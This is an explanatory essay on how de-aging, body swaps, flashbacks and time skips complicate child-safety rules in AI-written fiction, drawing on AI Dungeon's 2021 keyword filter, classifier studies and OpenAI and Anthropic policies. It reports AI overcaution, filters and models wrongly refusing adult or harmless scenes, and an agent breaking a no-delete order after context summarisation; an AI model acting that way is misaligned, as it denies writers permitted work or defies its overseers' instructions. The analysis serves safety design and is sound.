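# De-aging, flashbacks and time skips in AI-written fiction: which age counts for child-safety rules

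## How stories change a character's age, and why that is hard for a language model

Child-safety rules for AI writing tools forbid sexual content about anyone under 18, real or fictional. The rules are easy to apply to most stories, because each character stays one age. They are harder to apply to fantasy, science fiction and stories told out of order. A spell can turn an adult into a child, two people can swap bodies, a chapter can go back to someone's schooldays, and ten years can pass between two paragraphs.

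In a short example story, Ines, a 34-year-old clockmaker, winds an enchanted clock and shrinks to the size and shape of a nine-year-old. She can no longer reach her workbench, but she still knows her trade, so she talks her apprentice through the repair that will undo the spell. While he works, the story flashes back to the summer when Ines was 15 and ruined her first watch. Then the clock strikes and she is 34 again. Which of these ages should count under a child-safety rule?

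Nothing in this story is sexual, so it doesn't yet matter which age counts. It starts to matter when a writer wants the adult Ines to have a love affair in the same book. One workable rule is to use her scene age, the bodily and mental age she has in the scene being written, whatever her age elsewhere. An affair at 34 is then an adult's affair, and the scenes at 9 and 15 are about a minor and can't include sexual content. The hard part is working out her age in each scene.

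### Four devices and two orders of time

De-aging is a magical or science-fiction change that makes a character's body, mind or both younger. In Gosho Aoyama's manga *Detective Conan*, a poison gives a teenage detective the body of a primary-school boy but leaves his mind unchanged. Some de-aged characters remain adults throughout, such as the man in Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Rollback* (2007) whose rejuvenation treatment takes him from his eighties back to his twenties.

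In a body swap, a character's mind moves into another body, which may be a different age. In Mary Rodgers's *Freaky Friday* (1972), 13-year-old Annabel Andrews and her mother spend a day in each other's bodies.

A flashback is a scene set at an earlier time than the scene before it. In the Pixar film *Ratatouille*, a restaurant critic tastes a dish, and the film cuts to him as a small boy in his mother's kitchen. A time skip moves the story forward and leaves out the years between. The epilogue of the last *Harry Potter* novel, for example, is set nineteen years after the final battle.

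Flashbacks and time skips change which part of a character's life is on the page, not the character. Theorists of narrative therefore separate story time, the order and dates of events inside the story, from the order in which the text tells them. The entry *Time* in the *Living Handbook of Narratology* gives the critic Gérard Genette's terms, "analepsis" for a flashback and "ellipsis" for a skipped stretch of time. A University of Tübingen page on narrative illustrates the difference between the two orders with the *Aeneid*, which opens with a storm at sea and a landing at Carthage in Book 1, then goes back seven years to the fall of Troy in Book 2.

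Readers make this correction without noticing, but a program that looks for the most recently mentioned age would still find 15 after the flashback in Ines's story had ended.

### The ages one character can have

In the middle of her story, Ines has several ages at once. She was born thirty-four years ago. Her bodily age, the age of the body as the scene describes it, is nine. Her mental age, the developmental stage of her mind, is still adult, since she remembers her trade and reasons like a grown woman. Her stated age is the number the text gives her. If the spell scene says only that her sleeves now hang past her hands, that number is still the 34 of the opening line.

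Fan fiction adds another age, the character's age in the original work. Suppose Ines came from a published children's book in which she was 12. A fan who wrote her as a 34-year-old clockmaker would be aging her up, but her age in the original would still be 12.

| | Years since birth | Bodily age | Mental age | Stated age | Age in the original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-aging | stays | falls | falls or stays, depending on the spell | stays until the text gives a new number | stays |
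| Body swap | stays with the person | becomes that of the other body | stays with the person | stays with the name, so it may fit only the mind | stays |
| Flashback | falls | falls | falls | often stays at the number from the main story | stays |
| Time skip | rises | usually rises | usually rises | stays until the text gives a new number | stays |

Flashbacks and time skips normally change the first three ages together, so one correct date is enough to work out all three. De-aging and body swaps separate these ages, so arithmetic isn't enough, and someone has to decide what counts when a character's body and mind differ in age. The stated age is the easiest of the five for software to find, but it is also the one that goes out of date, because it changes only when a writer remembers to change it.

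Even simple addition can give the wrong age. Harry Potter is 17 at the Battle of Hogwarts in May, and the epilogue is set nineteen years later, which suggests he is 36. He is actually 37, because the epilogue takes place on 1 September and his birthday is at the end of July. A one-year error is harmless at 37, but between 17 and 18 it determines whether the character counts as a minor.

In some genres, characters do not age as time passes. *Time* cites Mikhail Bakhtin's observation that the heroes of ancient Greek romance stay the same age through all their adventures. Long-running comics and cartoons work the same way, so a model that adds ten years to a cartoon schoolboy's age because ten years of episodes have gone by will get his age wrong.

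### How a model carries a story

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, and compares it to working memory. In a story written turn by turn, each request from the user and each passage from the model is added to the window, and the model uses all of it to write the next passage. The model has no separate list of characters and their birthdays unless the application's developers supply one.

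A language model can find the sentence that gives Ines's age while it remains in the context window. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every query correctly when up to 7,000 facts about drugs, many of them near-duplicates, filled almost the whole window. Those facts were explicit and the questions were direct, whereas fiction tends to give an age once and then imply it through details such as a school bag, a driving test or a reference to "that summer". The narratology handbook sorts such cues by how exact they are. "He is twelve years old" fixes a moment, while "a few weeks have passed" indicates one only roughly. A flashback may contain only the vaguer kind, and the model then has to work out the age, often from a sentence many pages back.

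Models make mistakes of this sort, though the best make few. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an automated checker to count contradictions. Factual and timeline errors were the most common. Contradictions about dates came, on average, about 30% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode made roughly one error per eleven stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about one per three. Newer models have since replaced both.

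The checker caught only 55% of the errors that the researchers planted in a test set, so the true error rates are probably higher. Its instructions include ages that don't match the passage of time, but Li and colleagues give no separate rate for these errors. They also tested single long stories rather than roleplay, which is written in turns. The checker cannot tell a deliberate contradiction from a mistake, so Ines being 34 and then 9 is the kind of mismatch it looks for, even though that change is the plot of her story. Story length doesn't fully explain the errors either. *ConWriter* (2026), which presents a system for keeping long stories consistent, found that some models made fewer errors per word in longer stories than in shorter ones, while strong commercial models still became inconsistent.

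Stories that run for weeks outgrow the model's context window, so some of the text has to be left out. AI Dungeon, a text game in which a language model continues the player's adventure, usually cuts the oldest story text first, according to its *All About the Memory System*. To compensate, a second model condenses every six of the player's actions, with the replies, into a short "memory". The system also keeps a running summary of the plot, gradually removing less important information as the summary grows and compressing it again if it gets too long.

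The model may receive only a small part of the story's actual text. According to AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*, instructions, summary and fixed notes can take up to 70% of the context window, and past story text gets about half of what remains. In a 4,000-token window, that could leave 600 tokens, or around 450 words, for the story itself. Players can write character notes, but AI Dungeon passes a note to the model only when one of its trigger words has appeared in the recent text. If a scene calls the character "she" throughout, the model may not receive an age recorded in her note.

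A summary of Ines's story can be accurate but omit the characters' ages, as in "Ines, a clockmaker, is under a spell and is working with her apprentice to undo it." A model that continues from this sentence is likely to write Ines as an adult, because she has a profession and an apprentice. The opposite error can occur if the summary still includes "Ines is nine" after the spell has ended. The model may then refuse to write an ordinary scene between two adults.

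Nobody seems to have measured how often summaries of fiction lose a character's age, and the closest evidence, which comes from other material, is discouraging. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 drug facts into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Afterwards the model could answer only 40% of questions about the facts, and for the rest it replied that it did not have the information. Six turns of a game would need less compression, and a heroine's age is more memorable than a binding affinity. But the model in that test reported what was missing because it was asked. In a story nobody asks how old Ines is, so the model writes the next paragraph without reporting that her age is missing. Repeated summaries make the loss worse. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must keep a growing record of coin tosses in a summary of fixed size, and eventually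 has to drop some of them.

Summaries also often drop standing instructions, which matters if the safeguard is a line near the start such as "all the characters in this story are adults" or "keep this suitable for children". In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed instructions of this general kind in long sessions and had several systems summarise the sessions. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. In one experiment, an agent was ordered not to delete emails until told to. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before the summary but broke the order in 30 of them afterwards. Storing instructions apart from the summary and adding them back raised survival above 90%.

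The same remedy would work for ages, but the record would need to give Ines's age for each scene. An instruction usually applies until somebody withdraws it, while a character's age can change from one scene to the next. A fixed note that Ines is 34 is right at the start and end of the story, but it is wrong for her body under the spell and wrong altogether in the flashback.

### Why the rule covers fiction, and what it could cost

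Developers word their rules differently but agree that a fictional frame does not make sexual content about a minor acceptable. People defend the rule on several grounds. Such writing presents children as objects of sexual interest and makes that look ordinary. An adult who is grooming a child can use a story to persuade the child that abuse is normal. Fiction can also overlap with real abuse material, since a story can describe a real child under a changed name or circulate among people who also trade images of abuse.

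These grounds concern real children and the people who read the text, so the usual objection, that an invented child cannot be hurt, addresses only part of the case. Researchers also dispute how far fiction leads anyone to offend.

They also help with the question about Ines. If the harm lies in presenting a child as sexual, then her age in the scene is what counts, and in the middle of her story she has a nine-year-old's body, whatever her date of birth. By the same reasoning, a woman of 34 still counts as an adult even if chapter two showed her at 15, provided the adult scene does not return to her younger self.

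The opposite concern is that a model will refuse legitimate literature. Memoirs, coming-of-age novels and books about surviving abuse need child characters. Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings* records that she was abused as a child and afterwards stopped speaking for years, and readers with similar experiences have recognised themselves in it. A book can say that abuse happened and follow its effects on someone without a sexualised scene, so the rule allows this work, though a crude application of it may not. Survivors' stories very often begin with an adult and go back to childhood, so they combine flashbacks, a child character and words associated with abuse. A model fails these writers if it refuses because of that combination, without first establishing how old the characters in the scene are or whether the scene is sexual.

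## AI Dungeon's 2021 filter: matching words without knowing whose age they describe

AI Dungeon, the text game that keeps summaries of old scenes, was one of the first products whose makers had to enforce a child-safety rule on AI-written stories. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched it in December 2019 with a freely available model from OpenAI. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI sold as a service.

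OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it made an exception for Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). This allowed players to write sexual stories about adults, and many did. In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were also typing words that led the game to produce sexual scenes involving children, and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Screen Rant (2021) noted that the model also sometimes made harmless scenes with child characters sexual without any prompting.

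Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later account on the company's help site, describes the start differently. It says Latitude learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and brought the matter to OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to ban them. Latitude says it agreed with that decision. It could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked adult sex and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own, believing that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

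### What the filter stopped

Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April 2021 without telling players. Some players' stories stopped with a message that the AI didn't know what to say, Utah Business reported. The next day Latitude published a post saying that the test covered content including sexual or suggestive material involving minors, and fantasy content that sexualised minors "or those who appear to be minors". The written policy therefore covered a character like Ines under the spell, who is 34 by date of birth and looks nine. Applying it to her would have required software that could judge a character's apparent age.

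Latitude seems never to have published the filter's design. In its first post, the company called the filter an automated system. It later called it "a simple filter solution" and admitted executing it poorly. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes a blocklist and keyword searches. Futurism likewise reported that Latitude had banned certain terms, and the filter's false alarms are consistent with these descriptions.

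In the best-known false positive, players complained to Wired that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. TechSpot gave the sentence as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". The example rests on players' reports, since Latitude released no log of what the filter had matched. The filter may have looked for a low age close to a phrase with a sexual sense, such as "turn on", but that is a guess. TechSpot also described a player's screenshot in which the filter had flagged a question about a "green-jacket-wearing British boy".

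Two other cases are better supported, because Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, confirmed that they were errors. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports both. A player had written about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and the filter flagged the story just after a swear word. In another story by the same player, the main character was a mother, and the filter stopped the AI from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work.

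The filter also missed passages it was meant to catch, and Vice reported that some players posted screenshots of them.

### Why matching words fails when ages change

Suppose a simplified filter flags a passage as involving a minor whenever it finds a number below 18 followed by "year-old", or a word such as "boy" or "child". If a sexual word also appears nearby, it blocks the passage. The sentences below contain nothing sexual, so they test only whether the filter correctly detects a minor.

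| Sentence | What the filter matches | Ines's scene age | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines sold the nine-year-old clock. | "nine-year-old" | 34 | The clock |
| Ines still had the watch she ruined as a 15-year-old. | "15-year-old" | 34 | Ines nineteen years earlier |
| Ines, a nine-year-old until the clock struck, picked up her tools. | "nine-year-old" | 34 | Ines before the spell ended |

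Ines is an adult in every row, and the filter finds a minor in every row.

A programmer could fix the first error by checking which noun follows the number and allowing clocks, laptops and whisky. But this would fail on sentences like "She owned two clocks, and the nine-year-old kept better time", where no noun follows the number and the software would have to look back to determine that the age is a clock's.

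Checking the grammar doesn't fix the second error, because the number does belong to Ines. The software has to determine when she was that age, and verb tense is a poor guide because most fiction uses the past tense throughout. "Ines was 15" can open a flashback, where her scene age is 15, or the narrator can mention it during a dinner scene, where her scene age is 34.

In the third sentence, the number describes Ines only minutes earlier, before the spell ended. A filter can take account of the spell ending only if it keeps a record of what has happened in the story.

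A filter that matches words also misses cases it should catch, because a writer can make it clear that a character is a child without using a number or any word on the list.

Changing how much text the filter checks doesn't solve this either. If it compares words only within a sentence, it can't connect an age on page one with a scene on page ten. If it searches the whole story, it finds Ines at 15 in the flashback and her love affair at 34, and blocks a scene between adults. A longer search catches more real violations, but it also flags more novels that cover both a character's childhood and an adult relationship.

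Sexual words were so common in AI Dungeon that an unrelated "year-old" would often have appeared near one, making accidental matches likely. A player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021. Wired reported that 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting that they were sexually explicit. That figure is also a keyword count, so it has the same weaknesses as the filter in identifying explicit content, but it does show how common sexual words were.

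### The dispute over private stories

Latitude's staff reviewed flagged stories, including private ones, to improve the filter, enforce the company's policies and comply with the law. The company explained on Discord that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked mistaken, but might go on to the player's other stories if it looked correct. Walton told Vice that people read stories in "very few cases".

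Players had thought of these stories as private. In the same week, the security flaw that had left every story in the game open to outsiders became public. One player who had survived childhood sexual abuse told Vice that the game was a useful form of therapy because a player could pause or edit a scene at any time. If the filter wrongly flagged such a player's story, a stranger could read something close to a diary. The player said the changes did not feel as though Latitude had made them to protect survivors.

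The first version of the filter also banned players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some of these bans were wrong. Some players lost their accounts over passages the AI had written. Community members found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model to the game. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model, then discovered that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from such text.

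The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks. Thousands of players joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a new rival that used a model outside OpenAI's control.

Supporters of the filter replied that Latitude had to do something. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". Futurism thought the extra caution was more than justifiable given what OpenAI had found. Many critics agreed that Latitude had to act. The players Vice interviewed said it had a duty to moderate, and a Discord user quoted in Utah Business thought almost everyone might accept a ban on content about minors, but he worried that Latitude would keep extending it.

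It is harder to tell how often the filter made mistakes. Screen Rant judged that it mostly worked and that false flags seemed to be the exception. Latitude later wrote that even players who understood the policy had trouble creating stories "because of all the false positives". Neither gave a count. Latitude's admission probably deserves more weight, because the company had more data than any journalist and a reason to play the problem down.

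### What Latitude changed

By May 2021 OpenAI was requiring Latitude to use OpenAI's own filter. In August, according to Techdirt, the two companies agreed that the game would stop blocking players whose text triggered that filter and would send their requests to one of Latitude's own models instead. These models were slower but worked under Latitude's narrower policy. Latitude also stopped having staff read private stories that month, and it later changed its main AI supplier.

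The current system acts on what the AI writes and no longer punishes the player. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, private single-player stories can't lead to a suspension or a ban. The game generates several replies to each action and can deliver another if the filter rejects one. A filter for sexual content involving minors remains in place. Latitude acknowledges in *What are the AI Safety Settings?* that this filter is "not always 100% accurate", and players can report mistakes. A false alarm about a nine-year-old clock now briefly interrupts the game, whereas in 2021 the player could have lost their account over it.

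Word lists remained in use elsewhere. MIT Technology Review (2023) found that the image generator Midjourney was rejecting prompts containing anatomical terms such as "placenta" and "fallopian tubes". Its founder, David Holz, called the ban a stopgap while the company improved its AI.

### Classifiers that read the surrounding text

Classifiers have largely replaced word lists. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples and scores a passage for a category such as sexual content or bullying. Because it uses the words around a number, it can score "nine-year-old clock" differently from "nine-year-old boy". AI Dungeon now uses one. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* says the game sends its AI model's output to Hive, a content-safety company, for a score.

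Independent figures on how well commercial classifiers work are scarce. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested one, Tuteliq Detect, on fraud, gambling harm and bullying, but not on sexual content. A software company, ImproveIT Solutions, paid for the study. Language models wrote all 2,332 messages and conversations in the test set, and about half were harmless texts that resembled the harmful ones. In English, the system caught 84.9% to 94.1% of harmful cases, depending on the category, and wrongly flagged 0% to 4.3% of harmless ones.

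The system flagged none of the set's 126 accounts by victims of something that was already over, a result directly relevant to the 15-year-old with the watch. It could evidently tell a past event from a present one where a word list would have found the same vocabulary in both. Fiction is probably harder, because a flashback shows the past as though it were happening now, while a person describing an old scam usually makes it plain that the scam has ended.

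The system did worse on conversations, which are closer to a story written in turns, than on single messages. It caught 87.7% of harmful conversations, compared with 92.7% of harmful single messages, and its false alarms rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. It caught only 19 of 28 harmful cases in English text from a language model that had written little of the test set, so the headline figures may be too favourable.

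When harmful text is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong. Across all the English cases, the system caught 88.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. If one message in a hundred were harmful, the system would catch about 89 harmful messages out of 10,000 messages in total, and wrongly flag about 129 harmless ones.

Classifiers vary widely in how accurately they flag sexual text. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025) compared several on posts from adult forums on Reddit. Two versions of the same classifier found 89% and 60% of the posts they should have found. GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model, had the largest share of wrong flags. Newer models still sometimes react to single words. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples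 of inoffensive text that language models marked as unsafe because of its wording.

None of these tests measured whether a classifier can work out a character's age in a scene, which would depend partly on how much of the story it receives. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of a game platform popular with children, found that harmful roleplay often builds up over many messages and relies on what players leave unsaid. A classifier that scores one message at a time can miss it. A classifier could likewise miss Ines's age if it receives only the newest paragraph and the spell that made her nine is twenty paragraphs back.

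## How OpenAI and Anthropic write the rule

AI Dungeon's classifier checks text that a model has already written. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules about what their models should write, and both forbid sexual content about minors, including in fiction. Their bans don't mention spells, body swaps or flashbacks, so a model has to work out how they apply to a character whose age changes.

### OpenAI's ban on sexual content about minors

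OpenAI's rule is part of its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The Model Spec ranks the instructions a model receives by authority (OpenAI, 2025). "Root" rules come first, followed by "system" rules, which OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users. Next come instructions from developers, then instructions from users, then "guidelines", which are defaults that the context of a request can override. Nobody can switch off a root rule in a conversation, including a developer who builds a story app on the model or a novelist with a good reason.

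The ban on sexual content involving minors is a root rule in OpenAI's Spec. *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, Wilkins's article for Futurism, quotes the Spec's line that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". Fandom Pulse's *ChatGPT Bows To Pornographers In New OpenAI Update* is hostile to OpenAI's policy on adult erotica, but it reproduces the wording of the ban from about February 2025. The model must not "introduce, elaborate on, endorse, justify, or offer alternative ways to access" such content, "whether fictional or real", and must refuse any request for it.

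These verbs cover more than direct requests. "Introduce" means the model must not add such content unprompted, as the model behind AI Dungeon sometimes did. "Elaborate on" means it must not continue such a passage if the user has written one. The model also must not tell the user where else to find the material.

The ban covers text that the user supplies and wants translated or summarised. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, contrasts this prohibited content with "restricted" content, including sensitive personal data and hazardous information, which a model may transform if the user supplies it. A translator therefore can't use the model for a passage in a published novel that sexualises a 15-year-old, even though the translation would add nothing to the original.

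The rule makes an exception for non-graphic educational material, including sex education, and for non-graphic references to abuse in personal accounts of harm. The model should keep a factual tone in both. A survivor can therefore get help writing about what happened in a memoir like Maya Angelou's.

The exception is less clearly useful to novelists, because an invented survivor's history isn't a personal account in the ordinary sense and few novels keep a factual tone. But novelists may not need it, since a passage that records abuse without sexualising it arguably isn't sexual content. The wording leaves that to the model's judgement.

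In the Spec's example of a refusal, the assistant declines to write a sexual story about minors and offers to help with a non-sexual story instead. The ban needs to remove only the sexual content, so a book can still include young characters, friendship, grief or a first crush.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since February 2025. That September, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it renamed the top level from "platform" to "root" and placed it above "system", which until then had the same authority. Now even a message from OpenAI that sets the rules for a particular product can't override a root rule.

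OpenAI published the latest revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the document is now organised around five values, one of which is minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and no change to the "red lines", the Spec's highest commitments. One red line is that nobody should use OpenAI's models for child abuse, including creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's summaries of the revisions since September 2025, also collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mention no change to the ban on sexual content about minors.

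### Why a flashback can change which rule applies

OpenAI treats erotica about adults much more flexibly. Under the wording Fandom Pulse quotes, the model should not generate it except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". The model may also translate or summarise erotica that a user supplies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI described the February 2025 changes as a move away from "AI paternalism".

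OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits sexual content involving minors at root level, so neither developers nor users can override the rule. The prohibition also applies to fiction, including novels.

Suppose a novelist is writing Ines's story, and in chapter four she begins a love affair at 34. The model can consider what kind of book this is, what the app allows and how explicit the scene needs to be. Chapter five flashes back to when she was 15. The root rule applies from the first line of that flashback, and none of those considerations can justify sexual content. When chapter six returns to Ines at 34, the flexible rule applies again.

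The novelist, the app and the heroine's name are the same in all three chapters. Only her scene age changes, so a model that gets the age wrong also applies the wrong rule. If it misses the start of the flashback, it may treat a 15-year-old girl as an adult. If it misses the end, it may refuse a scene between adults and cite a rule that the novelist can't override with any explanation.

Missing text could be one cause. Like AI Dungeon, ChatGPT drops parts of conversations that outgrow the context window, and according to the Spec, the user may not know which parts remain.

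### OpenAI's delayed adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would make the boundary between the two rules matter to many more users. It planned to release the mode in the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it. El Español's *El 'Modo adulto' de ChatGPT no podrá generar pornografía* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from March, says the mode would produce erotic text but no images, audio or video. OpenAI had set no new date by then. Its model release notes from March to late November 2026 record no launch, though they might not mention a new ChatGPT feature.

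The delay was partly because OpenAI was having technical difficulty relaxing the limits on sexual content without also letting through scenarios of child sexual abuse or non-consensual acts. Under a blanket ban, the model can refuse sexual content without knowing the characters' ages, but once OpenAI allows erotica about adults, the model has to determine them.

OpenAI also had trouble determining users' ages. Its age-prediction system misclassified children as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had around 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that rate the system would misclassify about 12 million of them.

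The rules treat a user's age and a character's age separately. A 50-year-old novelist may use an adult mode, but it doesn't permit sexual content about a 15-year-old character. A 16-year-old user can't get sexual roleplay by making every character 30, because under the principles for teenage users that OpenAI added to the Spec in December 2025, the model should refuse sexualised immersive roleplay with users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI says the rest of the Spec still applies to teenagers as well as adults, so these principles add to the ban on sexual content about minors.

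### Anthropic's policy and Claude's constitution

Anthropic's Usage Policy is a contract with its customers about what they may do with its Claude models. The policy's child-safety section bans many kinds of exploitation, including grooming and trafficking. The clause most relevant to fiction forbids users to "fetishize or sexualize minors, including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model", according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). A note defines a minor as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction".

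The definition applies wherever a story is set. Two 17-year-old characters who live in a country where the age of consent is 16 are still minors under Anthropic's policy.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's rule were less specific. One had a single general clause against content that "exploits or abuses minors". In a later, longer list, Anthropic banned users from fetishising minors but did not mention fiction in that item. Roleplay appeared only in a separate ban on promoting paedophilic relationships. The current clause adds "sexualize", which is broader than "fetishize", and names fiction and roleplay.

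The longer list also banned users from depicting "child abuse of any form". Read literally, this would ban a non-sexual scene in which a father hits his son, along with much serious fiction. "Sexualize" is a better test for a novel because it depends on how the scene presents the child.

Developers who build products on Claude have to accept the same ban on sexualising minors. Anthropic writes in its guidance for them that the ban applies "in any context, including fiction or roleplay", whatever the product's size or purpose. A company that runs a romance app for adults therefore can't get an exemption by checking its users' ages.

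Anthropic describes how Claude should behave in a separate document, Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's reliance on rules. The constitution still has a few absolute rules, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, and one is that Claude must never generate CSAM. In the January 2026 version, the hard constraints are meant for flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks that quite likely. Claude should use broader judgement in less certain cases.

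For stories like Ines's, this means that a flashback clearly dated to when she was 15 requires no judgement about her age. If the story has moved between her childhood and her thirties, a scene with no date may require judgement about how old she is. The Usage Policy's ban still covers that scene if she is a minor, and a model with good judgement would establish her age before writing anything sexual.

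### What the two rules settle about changing ages

Both rules are clear when all of a character's ages change together, but much less clear when the body and mind have different ages. The decisions below concern a request for sexual content in the scene.

| Device | Timeline | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashback | Ines is 34, and the chapter returns to the summer she was 15 | Refuse | The wording of both rules |
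| Time skip | Two characters are 16, and the next chapter is set ten years later, when they are 26 | Treat as adults | The wording of both rules |
| De-aging | Ines was born 34 years ago and has an adult mind in a nine-year-old's body | Refuse | An interpretation of both rules |
| Body swap | A 13-year-old and her 40-year-old mother exchange bodies | Refuse for both characters until they swap back | An interpretation of both rules |

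In the flashback Ines is under 18 by every measure, and after the ten-year skip both characters are adults by every measure.

The rules are harder to apply when a time skip is vague. If the chapter begins "some years later", two characters who were 16 could now be 17 or 40, and neither rule includes a default for an unknown age. The model could look for other evidence of their ages, such as a job or a mortgage, or ask the writer. Asking takes one question, which a writer who intends the characters to be adults can easily answer.

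Anthropic defines a minor as an individual under 18, and OpenAI's ban refers simply to minors. Neither rule mentions apparent age, so someone could argue that Ines is still 34 under the de-aging spell because she was born 34 years ago. Latitude's 2021 policy for AI Dungeon addressed this argument by including characters "who appear to be minors".

The argument from her date of birth is still weak, because the ban is meant to stop stories from presenting children as sexual, and the spell gives Ines a child's body.

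OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model unsure how a rule applies should look to the Spec's preamble, where the company explains its purposes. Under the Spec, models should also follow the implied intent of an instruction as well as its literal wording. For Ines under the spell, the intent is easier to identify than the literal meaning of "minor".

Under another passage in the October 2025 version, the model should not let lower-authority text, including its own earlier messages, influence how it interprets a higher rule. A user can write that the clock strikes and Ines is 34 again, because the user decides what happens in the story, but can't change what "minor" means in OpenAI's rule. A note saying that Ines "counts as 34" while she has a nine-year-old's body therefore has no effect, even if the model wrongly accepted it ten messages earlier. The model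 should correct that mistake rather than stay consistent with it.

The body swap is the hardest of the four. It puts the 13-year-old's mind in an adult's body and her mother's adult mind in a child's. The daughter would count as an adult if only the body mattered, and the mother would if only the mind did. Neither company states which it would use.

Refusing sexual content about both characters is the cautious interpretation, and there is a good argument for it. The daughter has lived for 13 years and thinks like a child, so a sexual scene about her would be about a child whatever she looks like. A scene about the mother would sexualise the child's body she is in. The writer loses little, since the plot can continue without sexual content and the restriction on the mother ends when they swap back, though the daughter is still a child. If a woman of 34 swaps bodies with a woman of 60, neither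 is a minor and the question doesn't arise.

Neither OpenAI's rule nor Anthropic's mentions aging up, so they don't settle whether a character who is 12 in the original book and 34 in a fan's story counts as a minor. They also don't cover age regression, which the roleplay platform JanitorAI names in its guidelines, or conflicts between a character's stated age and the rest of the description, such as when a story gives the age as 19 but describes a child.

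Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The example of a refusal has the same weakness, because the characters in it are plainly minors. A model would learn more from an example with a de-aged adult or a body swap.

### Enforcement and reporting

OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and said the same of the updated version a year later, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company therefore uses other safeguards. In a document on user safety, OpenAI (2025) says it filters abuse material out of its training data, reports users who try to upload it, and monitors for attempts to produce sexual content about minors so it can block them.

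Some of these safeguards work only on files. OpenAI uses hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known abuse images, and a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn, which can flag possible abuse material. The company has found users trying to get its models to produce fictional stories and roleplay that sexualise minors, sometimes uploading abuse images as part of the narrative. Hash matching can detect a known image in such a conversation, but a newly written story has no earlier copy to match. OpenAI has to detect the story from its content, so it again has to determine the characters' ages.

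In November 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier for approved organisations that scores images, including AI-generated ones, for possible abuse material. Trained reviewers use the scores to decide what to examine first. The classifier has a similar limit, because it doesn't assess written stories.

Anthropic's policy commits the company to notifying the relevant authorities when it detects CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM, or attempts to coerce or entice a minor into sexual activity. Another clause bans sexualised fiction about minors, but the reporting commitment doesn't separately mention it. A sexualised story about an invented child therefore clearly breaks the policy, but it is less clear whether Anthropic would report it. This matters to novelists because a mistaken report could lead to an investigation, not just interrupt their work as a mistaken refusal does.

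### What developers can legally test

Developers normally test a safeguard like this ban by trying to defeat it, which is called red teaming. But testers who get an image model to produce CSAM may have committed a crime by creating and possessing it. OpenAI has pointed out that US law restricts this kind of testing.

The restriction matters less for text. US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, which excludes written stories. Prosecutors can still bring obscenity charges over text, and a company has ethical reasons not to collect such stories even where possession is lawful. But developers have much more legal room to test a model's written refusals than to test what an image generator can produce.

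Anthropic already runs tests of this kind. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report published with the models, describes child-safety tests that used both single requests and longer conversations and covered subjects such as sexualisation and grooming. The longer conversations are more relevant to fiction, where a character's age may have been stated many messages earlier.

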